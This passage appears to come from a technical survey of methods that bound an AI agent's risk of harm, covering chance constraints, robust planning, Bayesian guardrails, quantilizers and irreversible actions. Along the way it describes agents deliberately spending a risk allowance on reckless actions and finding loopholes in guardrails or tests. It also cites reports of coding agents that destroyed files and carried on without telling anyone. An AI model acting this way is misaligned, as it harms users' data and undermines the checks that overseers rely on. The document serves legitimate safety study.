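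The scenario approach draws N scenarios and looks for the best plan that stays within the limit in all of them. If a plan is fixed in advance and its true chance of exceeding the limit is above 1%, it has less than a 1% chance of staying within the limit in 459 independent scenarios. But a planner picks its plan after seeing the scenarios, and it tends to pick one that happens to work in them. The sampled method in the table above had this problem. Its routes avoided the obstacle in nearly all of the 100 disturbances it planned with, but hit it in 12.4% of new ones. More samples would have helped, but with 300 the planner took over an hour on a single problem, and with 1,000 the computer ran out of memory.

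The theory of the scenario approach allows for this selection. For convex problems, a standard sufficient number is

N ≥ (2/δ) × (ln(1/β) + d)

where d is the number of quantities the planner can adjust and β is the accepted chance that the sample is misleading. With δ and β at 1% and 20 adjustable quantities, N is about 4,900. If δ is one in 100,000, it is 4.9 million, and the simulator has to be accurate about events that rare.

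In *CC-VPSTO*, Brudermüller, Berger and colleagues (2025) criticise the scenario approach as usually too cautious and note that its guarantees are mostly limited to convex problems. Their method lets some of the sampled scenarios fail, but a smaller fraction than the cap. They call the difference padding, and its size depends on the number of samples and how confident the user wants to be.

The size of the padding follows from the binomial distribution. Suppose the cap is 5% and the user wants 95% confidence that a plan meets it. With 100 samples, the plan may fail in at most 1, because a plan with a true failure rate of 5% would fail in 2 or fewer about 12% of the time. With 1,000 samples, it may fail in at most 38, compared with 50 without padding. More samples therefore let the planner accept plans with observed failure rates closer to the cap, but take longer to simulate.

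For each scenario, the method finds the worst moment of the whole trajectory and counts the scenario as one failure if that moment exceeds the limit. It doesn't use Boole's inequality to add up the failure probabilities of separate moments, so correlated errors don't make the plan more cautious than necessary.

In the robot experiment, an arm has to move a ball-shaped tip across a conveyor belt as fast as possible. A box moves unpredictably along the belt, and the arm can pass in front of it or behind it. The arm replans as it moves, using the box's latest position. This means it has to allow only for what the box might do in the next moments, rather than for everything the box might do, as a fixed route would require.

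The guarantee assumes that the plan is independent of the samples, which isn't strictly true when the planner has used those samples to choose the plan. Brudermüller and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the method still works reliably in simulation and on the real arm. They designed it for tasks where breaking the limit is undesirable but not catastrophic, which includes knocking a cardboard box but not deleting a customer database.

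If an agent replans during a run and allows each of ten plans a 1% chance of exceeding the cost limit, the chance of exceeding it at some point in the run can come close to 10%. To keep the overall chance to 1%, the planner has to give each new plan only what remains of the original 1%.

### Spending the allowance on purpose

A chance constraint limits how often harm happens, whatever the reason, so the planner has an incentive to cause harm deliberately when doing so increases its reward.

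Suppose an agent can do a job safely, for a value of 1, or recklessly, for a value of 10, and the reckless way is certain to exceed the cost limit. With δ at 1%, the best policy is to be reckless in 1% of runs. This policy satisfies the constraint and has an average value of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09. Over 10,000 runs, the agent would cause about 100 disasters by deliberately choosing the reckless way.

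The Mars landing shows the same incentive in a realistic problem. With a cap of 0.1%, the algorithm chose a policy with a risk of 0.016%. A planner that could randomise would do better on its objective by using the riskier landing policy, the one planned for a 1% cap, about one time in twelve. This would shorten the expected drive by 60 centimetres but raise the risk sixfold, to 0.1%, a trade that mission managers would probably reject.

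Forbidding random choices helps, and both RAO* and Vulcan produce policies without them. If there is only one situation, the agent must then be reckless every time or never, and the cap prevents it from being reckless every time. But most tasks contain some chance event that the agent can use in place of a random choice. For example, it could be reckless only when a ticket number ends in 00, and its overall risk would still be 1%.

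A stricter remedy is to apply the cap in every situation the agent can reach, which rules out reckless actions even in rare situations. Vulcan's test on each run has nearly this effect, but a command that is certain to break the limit leaves no surviving runs to score, so a designer would have to forbid such commands separately. Applying the cap everywhere also rejects sensible plans, such as the one with a 5% risk after an unlucky start.

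The designer can also remove the incentive for the reckless action by subtracting the harm from the value of the task. If exceeding the limit does harm worth 20, the reckless action is worth −10 and the agent has no reason to choose it. The cap then serves as a safeguard in case the designer underestimates the harm. A limit on the tail average also works when the losses are large, because it accounts for their size.

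### Harm beyond the limit

A chance constraint also stops limiting side effects once a run has exceeded the cost limit, because it ignores the size of the overrun. If an agent has already lost 11 hours under a 10-hour limit, further losses cannot raise P(C > L). If deleting a shared volume would then finish the job sooner, the constraint gives the agent no reason to avoid it.

Ayton and Williams avoid the question by assuming that any failure ends the mission. That is reasonable for their example, an underwater vehicle that explores the oceans of Europa and may hit an obstacle, but a coding agent can usually continue after a damaging mistake. Ono, Pavone and colleagues partly answer the question by counting another failure for each further step in a forbidden state. However, each step adds the same amount to the count whether it destroys one file or all of them.

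The simplest remedy is to make the assumption true by stopping the agent when its total cost reaches L and handing the job to a person. This works if the agent can measure its cost as it goes and if stopping is safe, which it may not be in the middle of a database migration. Keeping the harm in the objective also helps, because the agent is then still penalized for every further hour.

Adding higher limits with smaller probability thresholds, as in the storage example, also helps, because an agent that has already lost 11 hours still has a reason to avoid losing more. Once the agent passes the highest limit, it no longer has that reason, so a designer using several limits still needs either to halt the agent or to penalize the harm.

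## Planning when the costs or the model of the world are uncertain

Every bound described so far depends on the accuracy of the planner's model of the world. Roboticists can often check their models, but the designer of a general software agent usually can't, so the agent's planner has to allow for errors in both its predictions and the costs it assigns.

### Robots and general agents

| What the planner needs | A robot avoiding obstacles | A general software agent |
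|---|---|---|
| The effect of each action | Equations of motion that engineers have tested | Services, permissions and other people's code, often poorly documented |
| The size of random errors | Measurements of sensors and motors | Few records, from tasks that may differ from the present one |
| The outcomes to avoid | Regions on a map | An incomplete list of harms with estimated prices |

When the dynamics of an environment are unknown, an agent can use a learned model of them. *DreamGuard* (2026) trains a world model on recorded runs of language-model agents, then uses it to estimate how hazardous a proposed action is. But learned models can make wrong predictions. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that giving such predictions more influence over an agent did not steadily improve safety. Using them to constrain the agent's actions sometimes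 helped, but the benefit varied across models and environments, and the constraints could reduce the number of tasks the agent finished.

### Chance and ignorance

Suppose a cleanup command has a 1% risk of destroying a company's data, and 1,000 companies run it on the same day. If the risk comes from chance, such as a network fault that strikes each company independently, about ten companies lose data. If it comes from ignorance, such as a 1% probability that the documentation is wrong about what the command deletes, probably nobody loses data, but there is a 1% probability that all 1,000 companies do.

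The average loss is the same in both cases, but more information can reduce ignorance. A trial on a spare copy would show whether the documentation is right, changing the 1% to either zero or 100%, but no trial can rule out a random network fault.

A planner with a single model accounts for chance within that model, but not for the possibility that the model is wrong. If the documentation implies a 0.01% risk of data loss, the planner reports 0.01%, even if the command destroys the data every time. A bound computed from a wrong model therefore does not limit the true probability.

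The natural correction is to keep several models and weight each by its probability given the data:

P(C > L) = Σ P(M | data) × P(C > L | M)

If the planner gives a weight of 99% to the documentation and 1% to the model in which the command always destroys the data, the risk is about 1.01%. This exceeds the threshold δ of 0.1%, although the risk under the documentation alone did not. But the result depends on the weights, and the planner may have little basis for giving the second model a weight of 1% rather than 0.01%. More cautious methods therefore use the risk under the worst plausible model.

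### Planning for the worst model in a set

A robust MDP replaces the transition probabilities for each state and action with a set 𝒫(s, a) of possible ones. The planner works backwards as usual, but assumes the worst member of the set at every step:

V(s) = min over a of { c(s, a) + max over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) }

If the sets contain the true probabilities, the policy's true average cost is at most V. The same method bounds P(C > L) if the planner counts crossings of the limit instead of harm.

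Choosing the worst case separately for every state and action makes this calculation possible, but the resulting assumptions can contradict each other. For example, the planner might assume that a token can delete everything when the agent uses it for cleanup, but nothing when the agent needs it to remove a faulty copy. No real token behaves like that, so the plan is more cautious than necessary.

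Erick Delage and Shie Mannor's percentile criterion (2010) accepts a small probability ε that the true model is worse than the plan allows for. In terms of cost, it is:

minimise y, subject to P(average cost under M ≤ y) ≥ 1 − ε

Here the probability is taken over the models M. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) points out that this approach is value at risk applied to uncertainty about the model, and that it becomes robust planning when the required confidence reaches 100%.

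The percentile problem is NP-hard in general, so *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) approximates it with a robust MDP whose sets of models are large enough to give the required confidence. This approximation can be very cautious. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with one action and three outcomes, two worth 0.25 and one worth −1. The outcome probabilities are uncertain and follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 10, 10 and 1, so the bad outcome has a mean probability of about 5% and the action is worth 0.19 on average. At an ε of 20%, the bad outcome has a probability of 18% in the worst model in the set, and the action is worth only 0.025. But a direct calculation shows an 80% probability that the bad outcome's chance is below 7.7%, so the action's value under the percentile criterion itself is about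 0.15.

The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes another approximation, from Delage and Mannor. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(ε × N), where N is the number of observations of the least-tried action in any state. If a coding agent has never deleted a production volume, N is zero and the result gives no assurance, even if the agent has data about thousands of harmless commands.

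The percentile criterion also averages over chance within each model, so it can accept a plan with a low average cost and a rare disaster. A designer can fix this by applying it to the probability of a large cost:

P( P(C > L | M) ≤ δ₁ ) ≥ 1 − ε

The inner probability accounts for randomness in outcomes, and the outer one accounts for uncertainty about the costs or the model of the world. The overall probability of exceeding L is then at most δ₁ + ε. To keep it within 1%, a designer could allow 0.5% for each term.

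### Inferring what the designer left out

Costs can be uncertain even when the dynamics are known. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward function that a designer writes as evidence of what she wants, and not as its definition. They assume that she chose it because it worked well in the environments she had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in training)

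A larger β means more trust in the designer's skill. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior, a probability distribution over the true reward given the written one.

In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She forgets that lava might exist and tests the robot on a map with only dirt and grass. On that map, a reward that heavily penalises lava produces the same behaviour as one that ignores it, so the test provides no evidence about lava, and the posterior over its penalty stays as wide as before. Similarly, if nobody tested a coding agent on a system with domain records, the agent would treat the unspecified penalty for deleting one as unknown instead of zero.

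This uncertainty has no effect if the planner maximises expected reward, because that is equivalent to planning with the mean reward. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example on a small grid with one unfamiliar tile, whose reward has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10 before any evidence. After learning from demonstrations, a planner that uses the mean assigns a value of 8.0 to the shortcut through the tile and 5.2 to the detour, so it takes the shortcut. Subtracting two standard deviations lowers the shortcut's value to 2.7, and the planner takes the detour.

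Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample a set of possible rewards and plan for the worst of them. They tried choosing one worst reward for the whole route, and choosing it separately at each step:

- Whole route: maximise, over routes, the minimum over w of Σ reward(sₜ; w)
- Each step: maximise, over routes, Σ of the minimum over w of reward(sₜ; w)

Choosing the worst sampled reward separately at each step is more pessimistic than choosing one for the whole route, but it was much more reliable in their tests. They suggest this is because they had only a limited sample of rewards. The whole-route version needs a single sampled reward that is bad for every dangerous terrain at once, while the step-by-step version only needs each terrain to look bad under some sampled reward.

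Worst-case planning also needs a reference point for reward. If the planner sets one action's reward to zero under every sampled reward function, it chooses that action unless another is better under all of them, even if the action set to zero was picked arbitrarily. Average behaviour in the training environment worked best of the reference points that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared.

In the main experiment, the training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test map. The robot avoided the lava far more reliably with inverse reward design than when it took the written reward literally. This was true even when the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw numbers for each square. But every method did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier labelled some lava squares as "target", which hid the evidence that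 they were unfamiliar. A cost model that sorts every resource into a few known types before assigning it a cost could fail in the same way.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava, and they expect it will need to ask the designer questions. The method also needs a prior that includes a reward function close to the true one.

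### Limiting the tail over possible rewards

Planning for the worst possible reward can make an agent useless, because some conceivable reward makes almost any action bad. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, replace the worst case with the tail average and mix it with the ordinary average:

maximise ω × E[ψ] + (1 − ω) × (average of ψ over the worst fraction of reward functions)

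Here ψ is the policy's average return under one possible reward function. Setting ω to 1 ignores the uncertainty, and setting it to 0 takes only the tail into account. For a finite sample of reward functions, the problem becomes a linear program. Brown and colleagues report solving versions with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

They tested the method on a factory that can either replace a machine's parts at a high but fairly predictable cost or do nothing and risk damage of uncertain cost. They drew 2,000 possible reward functions and defined the tail as the worst 1%. With ω at 1, the policy never replaced parts. With ω at 0, it sometimes replaced them in the second and third stages of wear and always did so in the fourth. Values in between greatly improved returns in the tail while slightly lowering the average return.

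In another test, an agent watched one demonstration that stayed on white squares and then had to decide whether to cross red ones. The cautious version took a shortcut through a red square, because the white squares might also carry a large penalty and the detour crossed more of them. When Brown and colleagues measured return relative to the demonstrator's, the cautious version avoided red completely. For an agent working in an unfamiliar system, comparing against what a trusted person did seems the better default.

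The method takes the tail over reward functions, not over runs, so it does not limit rare disasters. If every candidate cost function assigned the same size to storage Plan A's rare loss, the tail average over cost functions would equal the plan's ordinary average of 5 hours, whereas the average over the worst 1% of runs is 500 hours. A planner can account for both kinds of uncertainty by sampling a cost function and a run together, then taking the tail over the pairs. Brown and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee safety.

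### A Bayesian bound on harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for a way for an agent to bound the true probability of harm without knowing which theory of the world is true. They start with a set of theories that includes the true one. The highest risk estimate from any theory in the set is then at least as high as the estimate from the true theory. Because some theories are much less plausible than others, the method drops the least plausible ones before taking the maximum.

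It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps a theory if

its posterior ≥ α × (its posterior + the posteriors of all higher-ranked theories)

The theorem concerns a chosen probability ε that the bound fails. If α is less than ε times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − ε, the following holds at every step and for every action:

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept

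The proof uses the fact that the inverse of the true theory's posterior probability doesn't rise on average as data comes in. By an extension of Markov's inequality, the probability that the posterior ever falls below ε times its prior is therefore at most ε. If the posterior stays above that level, it is also above α, so the rule keeps the true theory.

Suppose an agent has four theories about a token it is about to use:

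| What the token can delete | Posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Staging only | 60% | 0.01% |
| Staging and old backups | 30% | 0.1% |
| Production, after a confirmation | 8% | 2% |
| Production, at once | 2% | 90% |

The weighted average risk is about 2%. With α at 0.1, the rule keeps only the top two theories and gives 0.1%, which is below the average. With α at 0.01, it keeps all four and gives 90%. If each theory started with a prior of 25% and ε is 5%, the theorem requires α to be below 0.0125, so the guarantee covers only the 90% figure.

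The theorem assumes that the true theory is on the list with a non-zero prior, so it doesn't cover harms outside every theory. Choosing α also requires knowing or assuming a lower limit on that prior. If the limit is one in a million and ε is 1%, α has to be below one in 100 million, and the agent must take very implausible theories seriously. A version for independent, identically distributed data avoids α by choosing the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm. But its bound is certain to hold only after enough data, and the theorem doesn't give the amount. An agent's data also isn't independent, because its actions affect what it sees later.

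Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a simulated machine with ten levers. Each lever's average payout depended on ten yes-or-no features and a hidden vector with 1,024 possible values. If a payout exceeded a set level, the machine exploded and the run ended, so an agent seeking high payouts had a reason to choose the dangerous levers. A guardrail (a check that can block an action) rejected any lever whose estimated risk of explosion was above a threshold.

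Over 10,000 runs, the guardrail with a very small α rejected almost everything, so it caused few explosions but earned little. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like the weighted average. Since each vector had a prior of 1/1,024, the theorem gives no guarantee once α reaches about 0.001. The weighted average caused no explosions at low thresholds, but the test was easy because the prior matched how the simulation chose the vector.

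The bound also applies to only one action at a time. If each of 25 actions has a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion during the run is about 93%. The guardrail therefore has to divide the run's total allowed risk among its actions, as in risk allocation.

### Successors from 2026

Calculating these posteriors exactly is impossible for a realistic agent, so a neural network would have to approximate them. The agent might learn to find loopholes in this approximation, which Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a separate predictor on a fixed dataset, with no reward for what happens after anyone uses its predictions. A guardrail then blocks an action if its predicted risk of harm is too far above the risk of abstaining.

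They argue that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. On their assumptions, such predictors are rare among the possible ones, and nothing in the training directly favours them. They prove that under these conditions training is unlikely to produce one. But the guarantee is relative to the Bayesian posterior, not the real world, and it does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, such as a wrong estimate of what a token can delete.

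Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, make the agent pessimistic about anything new. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models allow for a very low reward, such as −1,000. Long experience of good rewards makes this outcome improbable in familiar situations. In a new situation it becomes plausible again, and the agent has little to gain by taking the risk. If the agent otherwise expects the maximum reward, a 0.2% probability of being stuck at −1,000 lowers its expected reward below −1. At that level, the agent hands control to a trusted mentor, either a person or another policy.

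Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, and that its own optimising policy doesn't trigger any sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has done so. Both results assume that the true environment is among the agent's models. The idealised agent is impossible to compute, and it relies on mentors for a long time. With the settings in their theorem and a discount of 0.99, mentors would still choose about 70% of the actions after a million steps.

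### How search exploits estimation error

Picking the best of many tested plans brings the same selection effect as planning from samples. Suppose a planner has 1,000 plans, each with a true 2% risk of exceeding the cost limit, and δ is 1%. None of them is acceptable. The planner tests each plan in 100 independent rollouts and accepts those that exceed the limit at most once. The probability that a given plan passes is

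0.98¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹⁹ = 0.403

About 403 plans therefore appear to meet the threshold, and about 133 of them show no failures. A planner that picks the plan with the lowest observed risk will report a risk of zero. Running more rollouts reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. With 1,000 rollouts each, about ten of the 1,000 plans would still show a failure rate of 1% or less.

One remedy is to choose a plan and then test it on rollouts that were not used to choose it. If none of 299 such rollouts exceeds the limit, the planner can conclude with 95% confidence that the plan's risk of exceeding it is below 1%. A plan with a 2% risk would pass this test only 0.24% of the time, while one with a 0.1% risk would pass 74% of the time.

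But the planner can't keep testing plans until one passes. If it tested all 403 apparently good plans on 299 fresh rollouts each, there would be a 62% chance that at least one passed.

The alternative is to correct the confidence bound for the number of plans. To keep the chance of accepting any bad plan below 5%, the planner allows each of the 1,000 plans only a 0.005% chance of passing wrongly. Each plan must then stay within the limit in all of 986 rollouts, instead of 299. This number grows slowly with the number of plans, reaching only 1,673 for a million plans. But testing 1,000 plans this way takes 986,000 rollouts. It usually takes fewer to screen the plans roughly and then test one or a few finalists with fresh rollouts, correcting for the number of finalists.

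Either remedy takes a lot of computation when the threshold is very small. For a δ of one in 100,000, checking a single plan takes about 300,000 clean rollouts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of harmful text by sampling from a less safe model, which produces such text more often, and then correcting for the difference between the two models.

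Fresh rollouts don't help if the simulator is wrong. Suppose a simulator understates the risk of ten plans out of 1,000 so badly that they get the ten best scores. A planner that picks the plan with the best score will choose one of the ten every time, and further rollouts in the same simulator will confirm the choice. Better search can make this worse. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* argues that more capable systems are better at finding loopholes in training and tests. The planner needs rollouts from the real system or an independent simulator, or a limit on how hard it searches.

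### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) limits the search. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the announcement of her work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the problem with an agent that tries to win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Instead of taking the plan with the highest score, a quantilizer does the following:

1. Start from a trusted distribution D of plans, such as those that competent engineers write.
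2. Rank the plans by score and keep the best fraction q, measured by their probability under D.
3. Choose at random from that fraction, in proportion to D.

A plan in the best fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as it was under D, and every other plan gets a probability of zero. (A plan on the boundary gets something in between.) So for any event:

P(event under the quantilizer) ≤ P(event under D) / q

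If trusted engineers' plans cause a disaster 0.01% of the time and q is 1%, the quantilizer causes one at most 1% of the time. The bound doesn't require a list of disasters or a correct score. In the simulator example, if D gives all 1,000 plans equal weight and q is 10%, the quantilizer picks at random from the 100 plans with the highest scores. It chooses one of the ten misjudged plans 10% of the time, while a maximizer would choose one every time.

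The limit is the best possible without knowing which plans are harmful. If a method makes any plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D, that plan could be the one that causes all the harm.

A language model that imitates trusted people can supply the plans. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* discusses drawing several samples and returning the best. The best of 100 samples is harmful only if at least one of them is, so the probability of harm is at most 100 times that of a single sample, much as with a quantilizer whose q is 1%. The gain in ability is also limited, because a single sample is no better than the work of a random competent person, and the best of 100 is usually about as good as the top 1% of such work.

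The designer also has to know how safe the trusted behaviour is. If δ is one in 100,000 and q is 1%, the engineers' plans must cause a disaster in at most one in ten million runs. Few companies could confirm such a rate from their records. An imperfect imitation of the engineers may also be riskier than the engineers themselves.

Applying the method to each command separately quickly weakens the bound. If a disaster requires two particular commands and the agent uses a q of 10% for each, the probability can rise a hundredfold. If it requires ten, the probability can rise ten-billionfold, which makes the bound useless. The agent therefore has to quantilize over whole plans, for example by drawing 100 complete scripts and choosing one before it runs anything. The bound then holds even if a faulty simulator scores the scripts badly, as long as the trusted scripts are safe on the system where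 the agent will run them.

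## Handling actions that cannot be undone

If an agent's cleanup script leaves stray files that take ten minutes to remove, the agent can learn this from a few runs and change the script. It can't learn not to delete a customer database this way, because the first deletion is already the loss that the bound should prevent. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that can learn only by trying the actions can't tell beforehand which is which, so no learning method can guarantee it a good result.

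Small risks of permanent loss add up over the steps of a run, as they do over repeated runs. To keep the total risk below a threshold δ however long the run lasts, the agent has to reduce the risk per step quickly, and it can't learn how by having accidents.

In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to move an object on a table. When the simulator restarted after each attempt, no test run ended with the object permanently out of reach. Without restarts, the share of runs that ended this way rose from 10% to 95% as the targets moved closer to the table's edge. The share was zero when a shelf within the arm's reach caught the object, even though the object left the table just as often. The failures therefore happened because the fall was permanent, not because the task was difficult.

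### Kinds of irreversibility

Some changes cannot be undone, such as overwriting the only copy of a file or showing a password to a stranger. Others take a lot of work to reverse, such as deleting three months of bookings that must then be rebuilt from emails and payment records. Many deletions can be reversed only if somebody notices in time, because the backup expires or the provider erases deleted data after 48 hours.

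Plaut also distinguishes irreversible errors from irreparable ones. Nobody can unsend an email with the wrong invoice attached, but a correction repairs most of the harm. The harm that remains after repair matters more for a bound on the cost C than whether the earlier state can be restored exactly.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks with a known outcome, 40% were unrecoverable, 29% took substantial work to repair and 31% were easy to repair. People are more likely to report serious losses, so the share of permanent losses among all mistakes is probably lower.

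In the reports, repair often depended on somebody noticing the harm. The agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known. Where it was known whether and when users noticed the harm, they did so immediately in 83% of cases, later in 10%, and never in 8%.

Late discovery can account for most of the average time lost to an action. Suppose a deleted volume can be restored in 3 hours during the first 48 hours, and that losing it after that loses 1,000 hours. If somebody notices in time in 95% of cases, the average loss is 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 1,000, or about 53 hours. A planner that treats the deletion as a three-hour repair underestimates the average loss by a factor of almost 18.

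### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safety as the ability to return. An agent explores an environment it knows only partly, and at a random time T somebody recalls it. Its exploration policy is safe if some return policy satisfies

P(the agent gets home from where it is at time T) ≥ 1 − δ

(Moldovan and Abbeel use δ for the probability of getting home. Here it remains the acceptable probability of failure.)

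The probability of recovery covers both chance and the agent's uncertainty about its environment, so it can be low even when a way to undo the action exists. For example, if one of two commands restores a volume and the other wipes its backup, and the agent doesn't know which is which, its chance of recovery is only 50%.

Averaging over the possible environments before planning also gives the wrong answer. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a restore command always works and a 20% chance that it never works. In the averaged model, each attempt has an independent 80% chance of success, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to succeed eventually. In reality, the agent has a 20% chance of never succeeding.

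Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so they impose a stricter condition that is easier to check. They plan with the averaged model but subtract a correction for each uncertain step. For a step that either always succeeds, with probability p, or always leaves the agent where it is, the correction is 2p(1 − p). In the restore example it is 0.32 per attempt, and the calculated chance of return falls from 100% to 60%. This is below the true 80%, so the plan errs on the side of caution. The algorithm then works as follows:

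1. Find the policy with the highest corrected chance of getting home from each state.
2. Find the most informative exploration policy that keeps the average of these chances at the recall time at or above 1 − δ.
3. Take one step, update the model with what the agent has seen, and start again.

The test used a simulated Mars rover that could drive down steep slopes but couldn't climb back up them. The map covered 2 km by 1 km of real terrain, and each run lasted 15,000 steps. The table shows how much each explorer reduced the uncertainty in its height map, measured as entropy.

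| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The rover with no safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater, so even the strictest requirement in the table more than doubled how much the rover learned. A 98% requirement based on the averaged model did as badly as no requirement. Planning took about 5 to 11 seconds per step with a safety requirement, compared with 1.6 seconds without one. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) later gave similar guarantees with less computation, for environments where the result of each action is certain.

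The method doesn't directly bound the risk of a whole run. The algorithm treats the current position as the new home each time it replans, so the risks it accepts at successive steps can add up. A coding agent would also need a looser definition of home, such as any state in which the customer data is intact, because its job requires leaving some files changed.

### Learning which actions are reversible

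An agent that has no model for planning a way back to an earlier state can estimate reversibility from recorded runs. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) defines an action's reversibility as the highest probability, under any policy, of returning to the state in which the agent took it. To estimate this, the method trains a classifier to predict which of two moments from the same run came first. If a vase is always whole before it is broken, the classifier becomes confident about the order, and the method treats the change as hard to reverse. If a door is open before it is closed about as often as the reverse, the change is probably easy to undo.

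Software can steer an agent by estimating whether each action can be undone. If an action looks irreversible, the software can subtract a penalty from the reward, or reject the action and draw another from the policy.

Grinsztajn and colleagues tested rejection on a grid where walking on grass ruins the grass. They trained the classifier on the runs of an agent that moved at random. A new agent that used the classifier then learned to reach its goal without ever stepping on the grass during training, although it learned more slowly. In a pole-balancing task, random actions filtered this way kept the pole up almost indefinitely, in runs of up to 50,000 steps. The best scores of two standard learning methods were 1,152 and 2,801. The penalty version helped an agent solve every level in a set of 1,000 from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a badly pushed box can get permanently stuck.

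The supporting theorem guarantees only that the reversibility score is at least half the probability that the agent's own policy returns to the earlier state, so a score of 1% means that the policy returns there at most 2% of the time. A low score therefore shows that the agent rarely undoes the action, but a safety bound needs a guarantee that the action can be undone, and a high score doesn't provide one. The score also depends on what the agent tends to do, so every deletion would look permanent if the agent never restored backups.

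*Learning to Undo* (2025) objects that the method compares only moments within a fixed window, so it can miss a way back that takes longer than the window. It also objects that using one threshold for all actions means retuning it in each environment. Shaik and Venkataraman add that the method can't recognise an agent that is already stuck. An object lying on the floor and an object resting safely on a table both look the same from one moment to the next. But a fall has an obvious order in time, so this objection matters less for a check made before the action. A more serious problem is that the classifier, like a cost model learned from feedback, needs examples of the harm, which are easy to collect only in a simulator.

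A correct warning can also come too late. Shaik and Venkataraman built a shield that predicts the chance of recovery and takes over when that chance falls too low. In a navigation task with a small trap, the shield reduced the share of runs that ended in the trap from 63% to zero. With a large trap, the share was 88% with the shield and 89% without it. In a table-top task, the shield predicted falls accurately but prevented almost none, because the object was already sliding and the arm couldn't reach around to stop it. Even a shield with perfect knowledge failed there, so the check has to happen while an action can still prevent the loss.

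### Asking where experience is thin

An agent can avoid learning from accidents if someone who knows the right action will answer its questions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, analyse how many questions this takes. At each step, the agent sees a situation x and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has a probability μ of avoiding catastrophe at that step, which the agent never observes. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run is the product of these probabilities. Its regret is the gap between the mentor's product and its own:

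regret = Π μ(mentor's action) − Π μ(agent's action)

The aim is for both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question to approach zero as the number of steps T grows.

Without experience of an action, the agent has to generalise from similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's action in situation x′ is nearly as safe in a similar situation x, with a loss of at most k times the distance between x and x′, for some constant k.

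This assumption alone isn't enough. They prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks a question goes to zero, the worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe in the worst case, even though the mentor never would. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of situation, each with one correct and one wrong action, and the wrong action carries an average 0.0025% risk of catastrophe. An agent that faces a million situations and asks only 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 of the kinds. It acts wrongly about 450,000 times, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

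The positive result adds the assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough for ordinary learning methods. The agent keeps a weighted set of candidate policies, asks questions at random to update the weights, and usually follows a policy drawn from the set. It also asks whenever its proposed action is unfamiliar, meaning that no earlier situation in which the mentor chose this action is close enough to the present one. The random questions keep mistakes rare, and the questions about unfamiliar situations keep each mistake cheap. When x has n dimensions, and apart from constants and logarithms,

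regret ≤ T^(−1/(2n+1))

number of questions ≤ T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

With one dimension and a million steps, the limit on questions is 100,000, or 10% of the steps. With ten dimensions, the limit is about 720,000, and it falls to 10% of the steps only after 10⁴² steps. The agent may need fewer questions, but the theorem gives little assurance that a realistic agent would become independent within a useful time.

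Since regret compares the agent with its mentor, a mentor who causes a catastrophe in 1% of runs can't help the agent meet a δ of 0.1%. The assumption about similar situations is also doubtful for software. One report collected by Zhong and colleagues describes an agent that tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's home directory, because an unescaped tilde stands for that directory. The harmful command and the correct one were almost identical as text. The theorem requires only that some measure of similarity works, but the agent must be able to calculate it, and Plaut concedes that doing so perfectly is unrealistic.

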